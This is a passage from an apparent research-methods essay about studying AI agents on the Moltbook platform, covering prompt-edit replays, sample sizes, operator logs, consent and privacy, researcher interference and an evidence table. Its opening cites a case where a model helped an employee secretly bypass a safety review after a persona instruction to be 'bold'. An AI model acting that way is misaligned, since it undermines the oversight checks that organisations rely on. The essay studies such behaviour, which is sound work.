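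*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates a similar process. It finds an unexpected response, edits the prompt and measures how often that response occurs in 30 new samples. In one case, a model had helped an employee secretly bypass a safety review, and the system traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold". A similar line in an agent's SOUL.md could have a similar effect, and nobody reading the agent's posts would know.

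Thirty runs are enough to detect a large effect. For example, changing two parameter names in a piece of code reduced one model's errors in explaining it from 26 in 30 to 1 in 30. But a behaviour that never appears in 30 runs could still occur in up to 9.5% of runs, so measuring rare behaviour takes thousands of runs.

To replay a real post, researchers need the operator's logs. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes what OpenClaw stores on an operator's computer, including current and earlier settings, persona and memory files, conversations, and logs of scheduled tasks. These records could show what an agent had read and when it ran without posting. OpenClaw automatically deletes some temporary logs, so researchers should ask for them early.

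Operators who agree to share logs are unlikely to be typical. Researchers should invite a random sample, report how many refused and calculate bounds on the results that allow for the missing logs. Cleaning the logs can add further bias. *RealClawBench* (2026) turned real OpenClaw sessions into test tasks, but kept only those with a recoverable purpose, a starting state that could be rebuilt, a checkable result and content that was safe to release. These filters make sense for a benchmark, but a study of hostility that used them might lose many of the sessions it needed.

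Lee and colleagues propose building test platforms where researchers can adjust the rules and the agents' autonomy, for example by limiting what actions the agents can take. They warn that the more complex such a platform becomes, the harder it is to identify what causes a behaviour.

### Consent, privacy and interference

Gautam and colleagues say they needed no ethics board approval because AI agents wrote all the content. This is doubtful because people can also post through the site's interface. They acknowledge that operators may not have expected or agreed to have their agents' posts archived. To protect operators, they withheld the list of which agents follow each other, since it might reveal groups of agents with the same owner. Yet their published table of agents includes the owner's X handle, which identifies the operator much more directly.

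Brach and colleagues removed passwords and other personal data, but describe the result as "privacy-reduced but not guaranteed anonymous". They kept the post IDs and account names, so anyone could look up a post that is still online and read what they had masked. To calculate a design effect, researchers need to know which posts share an operator, but they could replace each owner's handle with a random code and keep the key private. Fröhling and colleagues also ask dataset creators to explain how people consented and how they can have their data removed.

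Studying the site can change it, too. The bot in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook* posted summaries of the site's discussions there and upvoted every post it mentioned. It disclosed this, but it may still have helped spread the themes it was tracking, because many posts on the site have no upvotes. The thirteen agents run by Wilson and colleagues had about 400 sessions each, with instructions to find three posts in each session and comment on them. They could have made up to 15,600 comments in a week, although rate limits probably prevented many of them.

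A study that only observes can still collect posts from other researchers' bots. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) argues that its data reflect "native agent behavior" because the collector never intervened, but the collector also saved whatever those bots posted. A public register of research accounts would let later studies exclude them.

### Minimum evidence for each claim

The evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. The table covers the four kinds of claim that a striking post can prompt, and adds claims about operators, trends and causes.

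| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| An agent has written a post like this | The post's ID, a copy from the time, and a log of what the model received and wrote |
| A certain share of posts are like this | A random sample of new posts, the crawler's coverage, the readers' error rate and a confidence interval |
| A certain share of operators have agents that do this | A random sample of operators, including those with silent agents, and bounds for missing ones |
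| Agents are doing this more often | The same sampling and definition at both dates, with separate results for each version of the instruction files |
| The platform causes it | A random change to the feed or instruction files, with a control group |
| AI agents in general do this | The same measure on several platforms with different rules, including occasions when agents didn't do it |
| A particular model tends to do this | Repeated runs with fixed inputs, several sets of instructions and unchanged replays as a control |

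### Would this cost too much or delay warnings?

Most of these standards take little time or money to meet. Logging failed requests and saving instruction files takes little code. Reading the posts takes longer, but at 30 seconds each, one person could read 3,000 in 25 hours. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of one of their investigations at $1–2. Replaying long agent sessions would cost more, but only researchers who make claims about models or causes would need to.

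A more serious objection is that adding controls delays publication. Summerfield and colleagues accept that models change so quickly that waiting for every possible control could make a study much less useful, and that early publication is sometimes justified. But they think researchers have put too much weight on speed. Li had good reason to hurry, since the platform was changing daily, but the dates the resulting paper gives for an outage contradict the length it states for that outage.

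Some warnings don't need a sample. A single demonstration was enough to show that Moltbook's database was exposed, and delaying that report to count the affected accounts would have been a mistake. Estimating a rate can also be quick. On 31 January, someone could have drawn 300 of the 44,376 posts in the launch dataset at random and read them in two and a half hours. If none had been hostile, the upper limit on the share of hostile posts would have been 1%, which would have been useful to anyone who had seen only the screenshots.

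Others may argue that weak evidence should be enough when the possible harm is catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that the seriousness of an outcome shouldn't affect how researchers assess the evidence for it. That seems right for estimating how often a behaviour occurs, but the decision to act can still depend on the stakes. A regulator might reasonably act on a behaviour that occurs in at most 0.7% of cases if the harm were severe enough. Researchers help most by reporting that upper limit accurately and letting the regulator decide how cautious to be.

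### What platforms would have to release

Moltbook could help researchers most by publishing the number of agents that received each post. Researchers could then calculate how often agents respond to what they read, without the company revealing the identities of agents or their operators. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found no earlier studies of how AI agents behave as consumers of recommended content, perhaps partly because this information isn't public.

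The platform could also release a random sample of everything agents submitted, including posts it rejected, hid or removed, with the reason for each decision. To study ranking, researchers would need the order of posts in the feed and each post's vote history. They would also need the version of the instruction files each agent had last downloaded and a random code that links accounts with the same operator. The company could give vetted researchers access to the more sensitive data without publishing it.

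Moltbook probably couldn't supply operators' instructions, because OpenClaw keeps them on the operators' computers. It could ask operators to name their model when they register an agent, but it would have no easy way to check the answer. To confirm which model wrote a post, researchers would need records from the operator or the company that runs the model.
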